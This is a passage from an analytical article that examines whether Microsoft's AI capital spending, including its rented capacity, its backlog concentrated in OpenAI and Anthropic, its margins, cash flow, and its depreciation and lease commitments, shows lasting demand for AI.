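Microsoft also rents capacity from companies that specialize in AI computing. In September 2025, Amsterdam-based Nebius announced a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion through 2031. That November, IREN announced a five-year contract with Microsoft worth $9.7 billion. Together, the contracts average roughly $5 billion a year.

Renting probably appeals to Microsoft because a company short of space and power can get chips running sooner at someone else's site, with a grid connection already in place, than by starting a new building. Renting also leaves Microsoft owning less if demand falls, although it must keep paying until the contract ends.

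To get that speed, Microsoft depends on other companies' construction schedules, as the shortfall in the September 2026 quarter showed. The contract values also can't simply be added to capex, because Microsoft will pay them over several years.

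## Whether the spending shows lasting demand for AI

Investors often treat Microsoft's capital expenditure as proof that demand for AI is strong and will last. A company would hardly spend $145 billion in a year, the reasoning goes, unless customers wanted what it was building. The inference needs four premises:

1. Microsoft builds in response to demand it can see.
2. That demand comes from many customers.
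3. The customers pay enough to cover the cost.
4. Their demand will last as long as the equipment and the leases.

Recent results give good support to the claim that customers pay. They give much less to the claim that demand will last.

### Building for demand Microsoft can see

In early 2025 many investors thought Microsoft had seen demand weaken. On February 21, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled US data center leases totaling a couple of hundred megawatts, and suggested that it might have more capacity than it needed. In late March they reported that, over the previous six months, Microsoft had abandoned projects in the United States and Europe that would have drawn about two gigawatts.

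Microsoft replied that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas but would keep growing in all regions, and it stood by its $80 billion plan. Its capex fell to $21.4 billion in the March 2025 quarter but reached $34.9 billion two quarters later, when Hood told investors "We know we're behind", according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

So oversupply was the wrong explanation. TD Cowen came closer to the truth in March, when it said that Microsoft had decided not to support more of OpenAI's training work and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up.

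But the episode also casts some doubt on the idea that the spending shows lasting demand. Microsoft gave up sites and within a year was short of space and power, so it had probably underestimated demand. It has to choose sites long before customers use them, and next time it could overestimate demand.

Microsoft also deliberately builds some capacity before customers need it. On the company's July call, Hood said margins in the division that includes Azure had fallen partly because Microsoft was scaling its AI infrastructure "ahead of growing demand". In April, Nadella said an AI feature in Excel "kind of didn't work until it started working", when a better model arrived, and that Microsoft had to be ready for such moments. Microsoft's own researchers use some of the new capacity too. In all these cases, the spending reflects what management expects, so citing it as evidence that the expectation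 is right would be circular.

### How many customers the demand comes from

On June 30, 2026, Microsoft's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet recognized, stood at $678 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Excluding OpenAI, it grew 25%, Microsoft said. The backlog includes both money customers have paid in advance and amounts Microsoft will invoice later. It covers Office subscriptions as well as AI computing, but excludes uncommitted pay-as-you-go use.

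Most of that gap comes from one agreement. In October 2025, when the backlog was $392 billion, an analyst asked Hood how concentrated it was. She said it covered "numerous products" and "customers of all sizes", CRN Asia reported. That month, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. By the end of December, the backlog had reached $625 billion, and 45% of it, about $281 billion, came from OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter*.

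Microsoft disclosed that share on January 28, 2026. The next day its stock fell about 10%, which took roughly $357 billion off its market value. Investors were also reacting to record capex and slightly slower Azure growth, so concentration was only one of the possible reasons.

OpenAI's share of the backlog has probably fallen since. The backlog grew by $51 billion between March and June, and Microsoft attributed all of that growth to customers other than frontier model companies, which develop the most advanced AI models. The two growth rates for June imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $217 billion, or 32% of the backlog. This is a minimum because it assumes OpenAI had nothing in the backlog a year earlier.

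The 25% figure still includes Anthropic, which announced a $30 billion Azure commitment in November 2025. If nearly all of that was still in the backlog in June, it accounts for about eight of the 25 percentage points.

Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft computing between November 2026 and May 2033, an average of about $6.8 billion a year, however much it uses, Herrera reported from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. If they do, Anthropic bears the loss first, and Microsoft is protected only as long as Anthropic can pay.

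Nearly 90% of Microsoft's fiscal 2026 cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier model companies, which is its best evidence that demand for AI is broad. This revenue is stronger evidence than backlog because Microsoft has already delivered the services. But cloud revenue includes Microsoft 365 and part of LinkedIn, which had huge customer bases before the AI boom, so Microsoft's AI revenue could still come mostly from a few customers.

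Microsoft's AI revenue seems to depend heavily on OpenAI. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings that put OpenAI's share of that revenue at around 70%. As a crude check, the $24.1 billion OpenAI brought in during fiscal 2026 is 65% of the $37 billion annualized AI revenue Microsoft reported in the March quarter. This compares a full year's total with one quarter's annualized rate, so it only shows that the estimate is plausible.

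OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue is also rising. OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the September 2026 quarter, about 11% of the company's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), compared with about 7% over fiscal 2026 as a whole. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by roughly $14.8 billion from the year-earlier quarter. If OpenAI's payments rose steadily through fiscal 2026, they increased by at least $4 billion over the same period, which would be more than a quarter of that growth.

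In October, Nadella was fairly modest about AI adoption by businesses. He said "the breadth is starting" and called enterprise adoption "a decade-long thing", according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Foundry, the Azure service that companies use to build AI applications, had more than 120,000 customers by then. Its revenue had more than tripled in a year, though Microsoft did not give the amount in dollars.

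The backlog stopped growing in the September 2026 quarter, when it stood at $677 billion. Commercial bookings, the value of new contracts, fell 12% from a year earlier, which Hood attributed to unusually large Azure commitments in the year-earlier quarter. New contracts roughly replaced the revenue Microsoft recognized, so the flat backlog does not suggest that demand collapsed. But the backlog would have shrunk without another large Azure commitment, from a customer Microsoft did not name. In her prepared remarks, Hood left out the growth rate excluding OpenAI, which she had given in April and July.

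If the backlog is still $677 billion at the end of December, its annual growth will drop from 73% to 8%, only because both years' totals will include OpenAI's large commitment. That drop would be as poor a measure of demand from ordinary customers as the earlier jump was.

### Whether the demand pays

| | March 2026 quarter | June 2026 quarter | September 2026 quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure revenue growth | 40% | 43% | 48% |
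| Microsoft Cloud gross margin | 66% | 65% | 66% |
| Cash from operations | $46.7 billion | $55.4 billion | $58.0 billion |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | $30.9 billion | $35.8 billion | $39.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | $15.8 billion | $19.6 billion | $18.6 billion |

Azure's growth has sped up even as its annual revenue has passed $100 billion. The 48% growth rate is not strictly comparable with earlier rates, because Microsoft regrouped its products in September and now appears to count GitHub, its service for programmers, outside Azure. Part of that quarter's growth also came from higher revenue per token rather than more computing.

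Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, including depreciation on the servers. For Microsoft's cloud business as a whole, it has stayed at about two thirds, but that average includes very profitable office software. In Intelligent Cloud, the division that contained Azure until September, gross margin fell from 66% in fiscal 2024 to 58% in fiscal 2026 (calculated from Microsoft's annual report). The division's operating margin fell less, from 43% to 41%, because Microsoft held down spending on staff and sales.

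On the April call, Morgan Stanley analyst Keith Weiss asked "who's paying for all this". His surveys of corporate technology chiefs showed no increase in expected IT budgets, and economic growth wasn't picking up either. Nadella answered that AI agents would lower a customer's costs or raise its revenue, and the customer would pay for more use. That explanation is reasonable, but he gave no figures for the savings.

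Customers' behavior is better evidence of lasting demand. Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, rose from over 20 million to over 30 million in one quarter. In June, Microsoft began charging by usage for GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, and customers then used it more than the company had expected.

Part of the answer to Weiss is that investors are paying. To the extent that OpenAI and Anthropic cover their computing bills with money they have raised, Azure's revenue depends on their ability to keep raising it. Microsoft is an investor in both. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June. That is about three months of its average payments, which is not unusual for a large business customer.

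Moerdler asked in April why capex was growing so much faster than revenue. Hood replied that equipment takes time to start generating revenue, that Microsoft had contracts for over $600 billion of services it had not yet delivered, and that the pattern resembled the original build-out of its cloud.

Comparing each year's capex with the growth in cloud revenue the year after gives a rough check of Hood's point about timing. Microsoft spent $55.7 billion in fiscal 2024, and its cloud revenue rose by $31.2 billion in fiscal 2025, or 56 cents for each dollar of capex. The figure was 52 cents for fiscal 2025 capex and fiscal 2026 revenue growth, a small enough decline to support her point.

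To get 52 cents of added cloud revenue for each dollar of fiscal 2026 capex, Microsoft would have to add about $75 billion in fiscal 2027, a 35% increase. Its cloud revenue grew 30% in the September quarter, and at that rate it would add 44 cents per dollar. Higher component prices would explain part of such a fall, but Microsoft has to recover those costs too. The measure is crude because some capex replaces old servers and some cloud revenue has little to do with new ones.

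Capital spending reduces free cash flow sooner than it reduces profit. In fiscal 2026 Microsoft generated $182.9 billion in cash from operations and paid $115.9 billion for property and equipment, which left $67.0 billion in free cash flow, down from $71.6 billion the year before. Cash from operations grew by a third, but capital spending rose by slightly more in dollars.

Fast tax write-offs on new equipment probably supplied some of the cash that Microsoft used to pay for it. The company's current US federal income tax charge fell from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion, while the tax it had deferred because of depreciation roughly tripled.

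Microsoft also returned over $43 billion to shareholders during the year and spent heavily on components outside capex. Its cash and short-term investments fell from $94.6 billion to $76.8 billion. In October Hood said Microsoft expected free cash flow to stay positive in fiscal 2027 but would also use "additional sources of funding" when the terms were attractive. Microsoft therefore no longer plans to rely only on cash from the business, though this is not a sign of distress, because it can easily borrow.

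Investors seem to accept high capital spending as long as revenue keeps up and companies still have cash left over. Herrera wrote that Microsoft's shares rose about 2.5% in after-hours trading on October 28, while Meta's had fallen the week before, when the company raised its spending forecast and reported negative free cash flow.

### Whether demand will outlast the equipment

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused large cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming unrealistically long lives for AI servers. He argued that two or three years is realistic because Nvidia releases better chips so often. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

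Nvidia told analysts that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they use them, and that chips it released in 2020 were still in use. Burry answered that a chip in use is not necessarily profitable. An old chip that still works may be a poor use of scarce power if a new one does several times as much work with the same electricity.

If Microsoft spread the $215.9 billion cost of its servers, network equipment and software over three years instead of six, its depreciation would rise by about $36 billion a year, or 23% of its fiscal 2026 operating income. This is an upper estimate, since Microsoft already depreciates some of the equipment over less than six years and much of the cost isn't for AI chips. A shorter life would not change what Microsoft has already paid, but the company would have to buy replacements sooner.

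Current evidence favors the longer chip lives, but it is hard to interpret because almost any working chip earns money during a shortage. Only a glut would show whether old chips can still earn money when customers have plenty of newer ones to choose from.

Moerdler raised that possibility in July. Hood said Microsoft could slow chip orders, delay construction, and use spare capacity for its own applications. She also said its customers were spread across industries and countries.

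Microsoft is still bound by the leases it has signed. At the end of June, it owed $443.5 billion in lease payments, including those on data centers it could not yet use, and $411.1 billion of that falls due after June 2027. Some of the leases run for 20 years, while the customer contracts in its backlog last 2.3 years on average, so Microsoft has committed to paying for buildings long after most of those contracts expire.

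Microsoft could afford a temporary fall in demand. Its lease payments due in fiscal 2027 are $32.4 billion, or 18% of the cash its operations generated in fiscal 2026. But if it left a leased building half empty, it would still owe the full rent and would save only the price of the chips it didn't install. Microsoft might pass unwanted space to a competitor, as it did in early 2025, when Google and Meta were short of capacity. In an industry-wide slump, however, they would be trying to get rid of space too. Hood's answer is therefore convincing for a short dip or the loss of one customer, but weak for a long slump across the industry.

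Nadella told Moerdler, "All of us are reading this 1873", and spoke of the need to "run an efficient railroad". The financial panic of 1873 began in the United States when Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had financed the Northern Pacific Railway, failed. Many railroads then defaulted on their debts, but Americans kept building railroads and using them more for decades. Nadella expected "ups and downs" in AI as well, but said "the secular shift is clear".

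The comparison also shows a risk he may not have meant to concede, since many railroad investors lost their money even though they were right about long-term demand. Their tracks survived the slump and could carry traffic afterwards. A server with a six-year life would lose half of it in a three-year slump, so Microsoft needs demand to hold up while its servers are in use, not just over the long run.

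### What forecasters can learn from one company's capex

People who forecast AI progress follow capex because more computing power has been one of the main reasons models have improved. Research groups such as Epoch AI track the combined capex of the largest cloud companies as an early sign of how much computing power will be available. To estimate computing power from capex, a forecaster has to estimate how much is spent on AI chips, divide by the cost of an installed chip, and multiply by the chip's performance.

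Microsoft's capex is an imprecise measure of how much AI computing power it is adding. The company does not publish the share of capex that goes to AI. Higher component prices raised its capex and the July 2026 change in lease accounting lowered it, but neither changed the amount of computing power. Adding up capex across companies can also count the same chips twice. If a specialist cloud provider buys chips and Microsoft takes them on a finance lease, both companies can include them in capex.

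Herrera reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Microsoft's $170 billion is a little under a quarter of that. The company's details on prices, delays and the split between chips and buildings can help forecasters correct the industry total, because its competitors buy many of the same parts.

Microsoft's spending is a poor guide to whether the industry total is about to fall. In March 2025, Google and Meta were already taking over capacity that Microsoft had abandoned, so a forecaster who cut the industry estimate because of Microsoft's abandoned projects would have wrongly left out that capacity.
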